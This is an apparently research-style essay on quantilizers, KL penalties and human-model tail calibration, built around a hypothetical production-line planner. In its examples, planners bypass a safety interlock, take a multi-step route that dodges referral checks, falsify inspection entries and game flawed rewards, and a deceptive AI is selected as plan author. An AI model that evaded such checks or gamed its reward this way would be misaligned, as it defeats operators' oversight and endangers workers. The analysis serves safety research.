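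The problem is worse still when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances normally die away. This happens because the demonstrations contain too little data to determine which of two possible systems the imitator is controlling, and a response that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result applies to smooth imitators that choose one action at a time, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In the paper's simulations, imitators that commit to several actions at once did better. Simple imitation also works if the demonstrations are varied enough, but a log of routine factory work probably isn't varied enough.

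None of these guarantees covers a planner, which has a reason to leave familiar situations. Even if only 1 in 100 shifts sampled from the human model contained something operators never do, a quantilizer over whole shifts with q = 0.01 could choose from those shifts every time.

The planner can also drift through small, ordinary steps. Suppose operators raise the belt speed by 1% in a tenth of their decisions, lower it by the same proportion in another tenth, and otherwise leave it alone. A planner that raises it in 20% of decisions and lowers it in 5% has a divergence of 0.056 nats per decision, within the limit of 0.06. By the end of a shift, the belt will typically run twice as fast, whereas the operators' random changes would typically leave it within about 10% of its original speed. The divergence totals 27 nats over the shift, so a budget of 10 nats per shift would have prevented the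 doubling, though it would still allow a rise of about 50%.

These figures assume that the operators' habits stay the same at every speed. Above the fastest speed in the records, real operators would probably slow the belt at once. Suppose they would lower the speed in 90% of decisions there and raise it in only 1 in 10,000. The planner's true divergence would then be about 2.9 nats per decision. A human model with no training data from such speeds may still predict the usual habits. The measured divergence would then stay at 0.056 nats, and the planner could keep speeding up the belt.

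## Correcting the model or the constraint

Designers can lower the human model's small probabilities, raise them, loosen the constraint in some situations, or pass some decisions to a person. Most of these remedies correct one of the production line's two errors and leave the other unchanged or make it worse. The baseline for comparison is the earlier planner with a KL penalty (β = 0.08, reward advantage 1), which takes the shutdown 21% of the time and the bypass 73%. If the penalty used the true policy instead of the learned model, those figures would be 96% and 0.3%.

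### Cutting off the tail

Developers of text generators often remove unlikely words before sampling the next one. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. What Hewitt and colleagues call ε-sampling keeps every word above a fixed probability. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

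If designers truncate a human model in this way, the removed actions have a probability of exactly zero. A quantilizer can't take them, and under a KL penalty the penalty for taking them is infinite, so no reward can offset it. On the production line, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps only the action of carrying on, because that action alone has more than 95% of the probability. The planner's probability of the bypass therefore drops from 73% to zero, as does its 21% probability of the shutdown.

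A well-placed threshold would do better if smoothing were the only error. Hewitt and colleagues show that, in that case, every word that people would never use has an estimated probability at or below a certain small value, so a threshold at that value removes all such words. In the earlier smoothing example, a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would remove the bypass and keep the shutdown. But the production line's model gives the shutdown a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the same threshold would remove both. The thresholds that Hewitt and colleagues suggest for text, between about 3 and 9 in 10,000, would remove the shutdown even if its estimate were right.

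In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five older open models over fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and counted how often the human writer's next token fell outside the set that each truncation rule keeps. Top-p with p = 0.9 excluded 8.8% of human tokens. A fixed probability threshold of 3 in 10,000 excluded 4.2% while keeping about as many tokens per step. At that rate, if exclusions were independent, only about 42% of 20-token human passages would contain no excluded tokens, though the researchers caution that exclusions may cluster.

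Their results also bear on whether the removed tail was mostly error. Under the fixed threshold, the models assigned about 4% of their probability to the removed tokens, and people chose those tokens 4.2% of the time. As a group, tokens with estimated probabilities below 3 in 10,000 therefore had a tail ratio close to 1, so truncation at this depth removes about as much human behaviour as the models' estimates imply. However, overestimates and underestimates can cancel within the group, and the measurement doesn't cover anything as rare as a bypass.

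*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reports that min-p gives better and more varied text than top-p, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) finds no clear advantage over top-p or ordinary sampling. Both papers judge text quality, which is a poor guide to whether a sampling rule keeps shutdowns and removes bypasses.

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a similar cut-off for a different reason. It trains a planner entirely on recorded decisions, so the planner can only guess the value of actions missing from the records, and choosing the highest guess tends to select the largest error. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), is *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which keeps the planner to actions like those in the data. In the version that *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives for a list of actions,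 the planner takes the action with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

p̂(a) / max p̂ > τ

where max p̂ is the probability of the most likely action. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, the most likely move has a probability of at least 1 in 250. Any τ of 0.025 or more would therefore always bar a move with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, including the one that won Lee his game.

BCQ applies the same filter when it estimates future reward. If the filter removes the shutdown action, the planner also values every future situation as if nobody could stop the line.

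BCQ can work well when the records contain good actions. In simulated robot tasks, it coped with noisy expert data on which ordinary deep reinforcement learning and plain imitation both did poorly. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the recorded people never take the best action in some situation, BCQ can't discover it, however large the dataset.

### Taking the lowest estimate

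Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed a *pessimistic imitator*, a human model designed never to overestimate. It keeps a weight for each hypothesis about how people behave and updates the weights as it observes them. A hypothesis belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the first three belong and the last does not. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it:

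p̂(a) = min ν(a), over all ν in the top set

Unless the hypotheses agree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks a person to choose.

Cohen and colleagues recommend anchoring a planner to this imitator, based on two theorems. Let w be the starting weight of the hypothesis that describes people correctly. By Theorem 3, if α is below δ · w, the correct hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if it started with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and designers accepted a 1% chance of losing it, α would have to be below 10⁻⁵. By Theorem 4, while the correct hypothesis stays in the top set, any planner within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the people.

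Theorem 4 holds because the lowest value in a set that includes p(a) cannot exceed p(a). No action therefore has a tail ratio above 1, so the planner's divergence from people is at most its measured divergence from the model. If people never take an action, its estimated probability is zero and the planner can't take it either. The quantilizer benefits too, because T, the largest tail ratio among harmful actions, is at most 1.

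This also defeats the argument from twin hypotheses. A twin adds probability to reward-maximising behaviour when the hypotheses' predictions are averaged, but it can only lower that probability when the imitator takes their minimum. If the twin has enough weight to be in the top set when its triggering event occurs, its predictions differ from those of the original hypothesis and the imitator asks for help.

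The protection has a drawback. Suppose an ensemble has three networks, each trained on a different week's log, and the third log contains no shutdown. The chance that at least one of the three logs contains none is 74%.

| Human model | Shutdown: estimate | Shutdown: how often taken | Bypass: estimate | Bypass: how often taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 10⁻⁵ | 73% |
| Network 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 93% | 10⁻⁷ | 3% |
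| Network 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.03% |
| Average | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 96% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% |
| Minimum | 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.03% |

Using the average of the networks' estimates permits both actions, while using the minimum practically rules out both. A single network trained on data with no shutdowns is enough to rule out shutting down. Adding networks would make this worse, since each one adds another chance that some estimate will be very low.

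Asking for help recovers some of the probability lost by taking the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose there is smoke, and one network has learned that operators then shut the line down 80% of the time, while another still gives a probability of 0.01%. The lowest estimates are 20% for carrying on and 0.01% for shutting down, which leaves about 80%. The imitator asks an operator with this leftover probability, so it asks in about 80% of smoky decisions, when an operator is useful. But if none of the networks accounts for the smoke, their estimates agree and the imitator doesn't ask.

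Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit on how often it asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the probability of asking falls towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be unlimited. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop.

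The formula is useless for predicting how many questions the imitator will ask. In a toy example, the imitator had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, from about half a million possible hypotheses. It asked about 487 questions on average over 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example if all the hypotheses start with equal weight.

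The theorems also require a correct hypothesis to be somewhere in the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. These researchers offer no general way to choose α, because it depends on a starting weight that nobody knows. The ideal version also requires far too much computation. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate it was an open question, and they tested no planner with such an anchor. They thought an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Networks that share a training method may share its errors. If smoothing gives the bypass a probability of at least 10⁻⁵ in every network, the minimum across the ensemble is still at least a thousand times too high.

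### Consensus between models

The closest thing to a practical version since then comes from work on untrustworthy models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe an algorithm for any k models that can produce samples and state the probability of a given output. It draws a candidate from one of the models at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k)

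where s is the number of models that designers assume are safe. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are or what counts as unsafe.

With s = 1, the algorithm samples in proportion to the minimum. A higher s makes it less sensitive to one odd network. For the three networks above and s = 2, the average of the two lowest estimates is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the shutdown and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the bypass. A planner anchored to these averages would take the shutdown 87% of the time and the bypass 1.3%. This is much better than the result from the minimum or the plain average, but it depends on the invented figures, in which only one network badly overestimates the bypass and only one badly underestimates the shutdown.

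Consensus sampling's guarantee is relative to the safest models, whereas the pessimistic imitator's is relative to people. If every network overestimates the probability of the bypass a thousandfold, consensus sampling will too.

The algorithm also requires the models to overlap. They do for single decisions on the production line, because all the networks assign a high probability to the operators carrying on. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially over long outputs. If two models shared 90% of their probability at every step, independently of earlier steps, they would share about 10⁻²² of it over a 480-step shift, and the algorithm would nearly always abstain.

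In the paper's main practical test, one of three image generators hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a generator at random would give a tainted picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tainted pictures for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. The test was easy because the other two generators were the same model and the third gave any picture but its own a probability of zero. The true rate of tainted pictures could also be as high as 12%, since the test used only 30 prompts.

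*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that changes what happens on disagreement. After R rejections, a coin toss decides whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates. On a production line, asking an operator would be better than tossing a coin. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) changes what the minimum covers, taking it over the rewards implied by several trained models. This guards against errors in the reward rather than in the human model.

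### Raising the tail

The simplest way to restore a missing action is to raise every probability estimate to at least a fixed floor. With 1,000 possible actions, a floor of 10⁻⁴ takes up nearly 10% of the total probability. With this floor, the planner would take the shutdown 96% of the time when the reward favours it, as it would under the true policy, but it would also take the bypass 96% of the time.

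A floor does further damage over many steps. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, after spreading a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The text turned to nonsense as soon as one random word appeared, because the model had no data on what follows such a word. A planner that takes one arbitrary action can likewise reach situations for which the human model has no data.

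Setting a minimum probability only for a short list of approved actions avoids most of this. Ten emergency actions at 10⁻⁴ each use only 0.1% of the total probability. The shutdown rises to 96% and the bypass stays at 73%. Designers have to know the actions in advance, so this works for a shutdown but not for an unforeseen action like move 78.

More demonstrations can correct the model if designers record the circumstances. Suppose they run drills that produce 1,000 shutdowns and add these to a year's log without recording the smoke. The log now contains 1,053 shutdowns in about 527,000 decisions, so a model fitted to it will overestimate the ordinary shutdown rate twentyfold. If the records include a smoke reading, the model can learn from the same drills what operators do when there is smoke. About 200 drills would be enough to estimate an 80% shutdown rate to within 6 percentage points,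 whereas a year of normal operation provides only 66 cases with smoke.

Drills can also lower an overestimate, within limits. If designers simulate 300 jams during urgent deliveries and no operator bypasses the interlock, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the bypass rate in such jams. That is useful if the model predicted 20%, but it can't show that the rate is as low as 10⁻⁸. Operators may also behave better in a drill than when nobody is watching.

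An experiment in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) gives some support to wider training data. Small GPT-2 models learned to add numbers of up to N digits, and those with a higher N did better on numbers longer than any they had seen. But when the models then trained by trial and error on numbers one digit longer than before, those with the widest earlier training tended to stop improving. Their remaining mistakes were mostly miscopied or repeated digits, which may take much longer to correct.

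### Loosening the constraint where the model is unsure

The same paper proposes leaving the model alone and weakening the KL penalty where the model's prediction is spread out. Vassoyan and colleagues multiply the penalty at each step by

((H_max − H) / H_max)^m

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, H_max is the highest entropy possible and m is an exponent that designers choose. The weight is 1 when the model is certain and 0 when it considers every action equally likely.

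The weighted penalty was tested on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and had to learn to add eight-digit ones. At a few points in each calculation, the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and one such mistake made the answer wrong. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at these points kept falling back to where it had started. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model solved clearly more problems. The task was narrow, and the model was tiny, with 85 million parameters.

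On the production line, the weighting would change nothing. The human model assigns almost all of its probability to operators carrying on, so the weight stays near 1 and the penalty for the shutdown is still 13.8β. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address overconfidence, which also made the human models of Rudner and colleagues so harmful.

The weighting could be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a strange fault leaves the model split evenly between 10 of 1,000 actions. With m = 10, the weight falls to less than 2%, so a penalty of 11.5β falls to 0.2β. This reduction applies to a bypass as much as to a shutdown, and it happens where the model has the least evidence for either. The pessimistic imitator instead stops and asks when it is this uncertain. Vassoyan and colleagues could safely relax the penalty under uncertainty because a wrong sum hurts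 nobody and their reward checked every answer.

Some researchers try to protect only the useful rare choices. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that trial-and-error training gradually eliminates words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which start new lines of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general didn't help, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost". But among unlikely words, the useful ones had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones.

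Their method uses that difference by discarding words with less than 2% of the most likely word's probability and treating the other unlikely words as worth keeping. When one of the kept words appears in a failed attempt, a penalty stops training from pushing its probability towards zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method.

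The method relies on useful rare choices being more probable than useless ones. On the production line, the model gives the bypass a higher probability than the shutdown, so any cut-off that keeps the shutdown also keeps the bypass. The 2% cut-off would discard both. The method also preserves whatever the planner already does, and doesn't check its probabilities against people's.

### Asking a person

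If the planner selects an action whose estimated probability is below some threshold, it can refer the choice to an operator. This is the only remedy here that adds information about both errors when the decision is made. An operator can approve the shutdown and refuse the bypass, whatever the model's estimates are.

An operator can judge whether an action is acceptable, which even a perfect human model can't do, because it only estimates how likely people are to think of the action. Few players would have thought of AlphaGo's move 37, but a strong player who saw the program's reasons might well have allowed it.

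The workload depends on how often the planner selects rare actions, and optimising for reward can make it select them far more often than people do. The table assumes one decision per minute and uses illustrative figures for the probability that the model assigns to its tail. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can select tail actions up to 100 times as often as a planner that copies the model.

| Refer actions below | Model's total probability there | Referrals a day, copying the model | Referrals a day, quantilizer (at most) |
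|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 14 | 1,440 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 1.4 | 144 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 1 a week | 14 |

At two minutes each, 14 referrals take about half an hour a day. The maximum of 1,440 would occupy two people around the clock, and they could run the line themselves instead. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ or lower takes less operator time but misses the bypass, because the model's estimate for the bypass is 10⁻⁵ and only actions with estimates below the threshold are referred. To be safe, the threshold has to exceed the highest estimate that the model gives to any dangerous action, so a model that overestimates these probabilities more needs a higher threshold and takes more of its operators' time.

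Grouping the questions can make them less disruptive. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a method by Hoque and colleagues in which the imitator starts querying the person when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when it falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

Designers should be careful about training the human model on operators' answers to approval requests. An operator might approve an action they would never have chosen themselves, so counting approvals as ordinary human choices would inflate the model's probabilities for whatever the planner tends to propose. Refusals are safer to learn from. Operators who face hundreds of requests a day may also start to approve them without looking, which makes their approvals useless both as a check on the planner and as training data.

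If a planner has to wait ten minutes for permission to stop the line when there is smoke, the delay may also ruin the motor. When an action is safe and easy to reverse, the planner can act first and tell the operator afterwards.

### Which remedy fits

Where missing an action would be harmful and a strange action would only waste some time, designers should start with the model's inputs and data by adding the smoke sensor, running the drills, and recording the circumstances. If known emergency actions still have low estimates, setting a minimum probability for each action on an approved list is easy to do and has predictable effects. Loosening the penalty in uncertain situations should come last, and only if the reward is reliable there. Truncation and the ensemble minimum are poor choices because both can rule out an action whose estimated probability is merely low.

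If one strange action could injure somebody, the order of remedies changes, and a general floor or a looser penalty would be reckless. Designers should start with referral, because it doesn't require the model to be right about the tail, and set the threshold high enough to catch the known dangers. If nobody is available to answer, they can truncate the model well above its largest known overestimate and accept the loss of rare legitimate actions. An ensemble can add protection against errors that its networks don't share.

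A combination of remedies protects the production line from both errors better than any single remedy. Designers can always permit the shutdown, which loses an hour of production if the planner misuses it, and refer every other action with an estimated probability below 10⁻⁴ to a person. The planner could still take the five-step route around the interlock, because each step has a probability of 1 in 40 and none prompts a referral. To prevent this, designers would also have to refer any plan that ends with the interlock off, whatever the probabilities of its steps.

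## Objections to quantilization and KL anchoring that rest on the tail

Critics of quantilizers and KL penalties have raised several problems that involve rare actions. More accurate small probabilities can solve only the problems that inaccurate ones cause. Some would remain, or get worse, even if designers had the true human policy.

### Abilities the human model lacks

In Taylor's Sudoku example, the human model can't reproduce the person's reasoning. Suppose the person solves a puzzle nine times in ten and the model once in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. With q at one in a million, it could succeed every time, but its hidden harm could be a million times the model's average. A planner with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for the solution succeeds 21% of the time at β = 0.08 and almost always at β = 0.05. This planner may fill in the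 cells in an order that no person would use, which is harmless in Sudoku but could be dangerous where the method matters.

An accurate human model would fully answer this objection, because the right solution isn't a rare action for people. But designers can't get that accuracy by adjusting a few small probabilities. To put the solution on a list of approved actions, they would have to solve the puzzle themselves.

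In *Against mimicry*, Christiano points out that when a system can't imitate people exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates them. He considered maximisation a sensible fallback, and the only one that researchers really understood at the time, but he wanted to avoid its possible dangers. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes an alternative called "meeting halfway", in which people demonstrate the task in ways the system can imitate, and can inspect the current model while they work out how. For Sudoku, a person might write down each number they rule out and why. This limits the planner to methods that both it and the person can carry out. The human policy also becomes that of people working in this unusual way, so designers need new records to estimate it.

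### Useful actions that are rare among people too

Some tasks require actions that people almost never take, so a planner restricted to likely actions can't complete them. Suppose a person's plan succeeds with probability s and ends in catastrophe with probability c. A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans needs a q of at most s to always succeed. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a post about applying quantilization repeatedly, gives c/q as the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is then a bound of at least c/s.

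If 1 operator in 100 would diagnose a machine fault, and 1 attempt in 10 million ends in catastrophe, the guarantee limits the probability of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, which may be acceptable. If the task is instead to find a drug that only one research plan in a trillion would discover, the same catastrophe rate gives a limit of 100,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The drug plan might still be safe, but the guarantee gives no reason to think so, even if every probability in the human model is right.

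A more accurate model could even leave the planner with less freedom. If the model's input included everything about an operator's circumstances, it might predict the next action with near certainty, and a quantilizer could then do little except copy that action. To avoid this, designers could average the predictions over small changes in those circumstances, such as the order of the options on a screen or a passing thought. But the probabilities in the tail would then depend on which changes the designers included, and they could not use logs to check that they had chosen correctly.

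One reply is to use quantilizers only for modest tasks. The full title of Taylor's paper specifies "limited optimization", so quantilizers aren't meant to discover unprecedented drugs. Imitation also leaves some room to outperform people. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five ways this can happen, one of which is that people's answers are noisy. If 60% of operators answer each question correctly, a system that always gives the most common answer is right every time. It improves on people by dropping their mistakes, which doesn't require any rare action.

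Another reply is to build an unusual plan out of ordinary steps. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, and at each one people make the best choice 1 time in 10. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 can make the best choice every time, although people would complete the same plan with probability only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As with the five-step route around the interlock, the guarantee covers single steps but not the plan. This may be enough if the main danger is a chemical spill at some step, but not if the danger lies in the finished product.

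### Unwanted authors

A language model trained on human writing can easily be made into a quantilizer by asking it for many plans and keeping the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that such a quantilizer becomes dangerous to the same extent that it becomes powerful. With one sample, the planner is about as capable and as safe as a random good person. With many samples, the best plan may imitate an excellent biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

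Selecting plans by a strict standard can favour the wrong author, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model attributes one text in a million to a deceptive AI and the rest to human experts. If experts meet the standard once in 10,000 attempts and the AI always meets it, about 1% of the plans that pass come from the AI. If designers raise the standard so that experts meet it only once in 10 million attempts, while the AI still always meets it, the AI's share rises to 91%.

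Prompting a model also selects among texts. In an online comment, Carey describes language models as quantilizers whose q is the likelihood that a person would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. If one text in a billion opens with a prompt such as "you are an extremely capable and good person", q is already 10⁻⁹ before anybody ranks the answers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that ranking is an inefficient way to gain ability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 samples, which provide less than 7 bits of selection.

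Whether an accurate tail would help depends on what the model is meant to imitate. If it is meant to imitate human experts, any probability it gives to a deceptive AI is too high, and correcting the error removes the AI from the sample. If it is meant to imitate text from the web, that probability may be accurate, because the web contains stories about deceptive AIs and text written by AIs. Designers would then need different training data. Neither a more accurate tail nor different data deals with human authors whom the designers would trust less than the average expert.

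One commenter on the post says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than planners with no generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. Quantilizers compare well with those planners when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. Another commenter suggests asking for merely good work and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's standard for good work gradually rises. The post's author doubts that this would be safe, because there may be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model.

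Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction and explain why they think each fails. If they are right, the generative model is probably safe by itself, but a planner that selects one in a million of the model's outputs may still be unsafe, because selection can turn a negligible share of bad outputs into a large one.

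### Misconduct that people really commit

A perfectly calibrated tail includes the bad things people do. Suppose operators falsify an inspection entry in 1 of 2,000 decisions to save time, and the human model matches this rate exactly. At one decision a minute, they falsify an entry about 263 times a year. If 1 false entry in 10,000 hides a defect that injures somebody, that is about one injury every 38 years.

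A reward based on output ranks falsification first because it saves time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then falsify entries in 5% of its decisions, or 72 times a day, and cause about 2.6 injuries a year. Its expected harm is 100 times the operators', the maximum the guarantee allows. A planner with a KL penalty (β = 0.08, reward advantage 1) would falsify entries 99% of the time.

In this case an error in the tail would have protected people. If the model had underestimated falsification a hundredfold, the quantilizer could falsify entries no more often than the operators do. Correcting the model would multiply the injuries by 100. Any protection from the pessimistic imitator would also come only from its errors, because its theorems guarantee only that it does not overestimate how often people take an action.

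Designers can choose better people for the model to imitate. If 1 operator in 20 does all the falsifying, and designers can identify that operator, they can train the model on the other 19. Deleting the false entries from the log is less reliable, because the model may still give falsification a probability of 10⁻⁵ by generalising from other actions. The quantilizer could then falsify about twice as many entries as the operators did. A larger q limits misconduct more dependably. With q = 0.5, the planner can at most double the rate of any kind of misconduct, but it also gains little over imitation.

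Repeated quantilization makes the problem worse. *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers a system in which each round of quantilization chooses the reward and base distribution for the next. If each round can add risk, the upper bound on total risk grows until it is useless. A comment under the post suggests requiring each round to halve the previous round's chance of catastrophe. The total risk would then be at most twice the first round's, but only if the system can estimate its successors' risks correctly.

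### Which hidden rewards quantilization can handle

Even with an accurate human model, a quantilizer works only if q suits the task. Suppose 1% of operators' decisions are skilful adjustments that earn a reward of 0.8, and 0.01% disable a sensor, which earns 1 but ruins the machine. All other decisions earn 0.

- With q = 0.5, the planner makes a skilful adjustment only 2% of the time, so it achieves little.
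- With q = 0.01, it makes one 99% of the time and ruins the machine 1% of the time.
- With q = 0.0001, it always ruins the machine.

If disabling the sensor were the only way to earn a high reward, no value of q would help, and the designers would need a different reward. In this example, they could also discard the top 0.1% of the model's probability, which removes the sensor trick and keeps most of the skilful adjustments. Both this cut and the choice of q depend on tail calibration. If the model overestimated the probability of the sensor trick a hundredfold, the cut would leave most of that probability, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and no cut would disable the sensor every time.

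Carey asks what a quantilizer can guarantee when the stated reward omits benefits as well as harms. Let the *hidden reward* be everything of value that the stated reward r leaves out, positive or negative, and suppose that its average over people's actions is at least −k. If no action has a hidden reward above b, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least

E_π[r] − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

As before, no other planner has a better worst case. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the loss from hidden effects is at most 0.1 in Taylor's original case, which allows no hidden benefits (b = 0). If hidden benefits can reach 0.01, the maximum loss rises by 0.99, because benefits can offset harms in the human average and the planner may then repeat the harms without the benefits.

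Suppose operators grease a bearing in 1 of 1,000 decisions, with a hidden benefit of 1,000, and overload a motor equally often, with a hidden harm of 1,000. Their hidden reward averages zero, so k = 0. Now suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses a reward that ranks overloading first and greasing last. It would overload the motor in 10% of decisions and lose 100 per decision on average. Increasing the benefit and harm equally would increase this loss without limit. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation, depending on the numbers.

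Carey's theorem requires a limit on hidden benefit. It allows a single action to be arbitrarily harmful, provided that people take it rarely enough to keep their average hidden loss within k. A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reverses the condition and requires an upper limit on each action's hidden loss. A limit on hidden benefit is plausible for a narrow task in which people have shown everything important that the reward omits, but it is hard to defend for an autonomous system whose actions have effects over many years.

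Carey also compared quantilizers with pure imitation and pure optimisation in three simulated tasks, giving each planner a flawed reward.

| Task | Reward the planner received | What the optimiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive to a finish line | Position further to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell | Clearly better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
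| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimiser in every task but clearly beat imitation in only one, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball. It gave none for Hopper, but people who leaned further forward in that task also tended to hop better, so selecting demonstrations by lean also selected better ones.

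Tail calibration alone cannot explain these mixed results. Carey's quantilizers selected from recorded episodes, so the selection could not introduce an action that people never took. Data was even scarcer for Mountain Car and Video Pinball than for Hopper. At q = 0.01, about nine of the 901 Mountain Car recordings and four of the 380 Video Pinball recordings are left to learn from. A network trained on so few examples may play badly even if the selection was sound.

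### Errors in the reward

Some failures would occur even with a perfect human model because the reward is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. The result depends on whether X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The tail here refers to large reward errors, not rare human actions.

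For example, suppose that when people act, the reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1, and that the highest rewards are errors. A planner could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. This would raise its average reward by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15 nats from real people. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 would add just as much, at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, for any target average reward and any positive divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence. If the true value V is light-tailed, the planner's average V stays close to the base policy's.

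Despite the name, the planner in this theorem ends up no better than the base policy, which is not necessarily a disaster. Quantilizers face a similar limit. If the error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting actions with ever higher rewards eventually brings no gain in average true value, because nearly all the selected actions score highly because of error.

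If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then V grows without limit as designers weaken the KL penalty. Without independence this can fail, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are large for actions of ordinary value and zero for very good or very bad ones, so the highest rewards go to ordinary actions with large errors, and selecting for high reward yields no gain in true value.

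Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for chatbots. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the rewards of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search could not cover all possible sequences, and these were small models from several years ago. In the discussion of this work under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one commenter expects true value to be as heavy-tailed as error, and argues that almost any outcome is possible if the two aren't independent.

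Designers can prevent the extreme case by bounding the reward, as on the production line, where it runs from 0 to 1. But a stock-trading planner with a bounded reward would score a large loss the same as a ruinous one. Bounding the reward also doesn't fix ordinary errors in it. If the reward wrongly scores falsified inspections 1 higher than honest ones, improving the human model won't correct that.

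Two recent papers give more specific forms of the objection that staying close to human behaviour is a poor substitute for a correct reward. *MONA* (2025) objects that KL distance has no direct connection to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising an action is. It adds that designers can't easily choose the strength of the penalty if they can't detect reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes that the reward's error has a known upper limit at each distance from the base policy. The distance then limits how much error the planner can exploit but doesn't determine where the error is, so a planner allowed to move further from the base policy might never reach the region where the reward is wrong.

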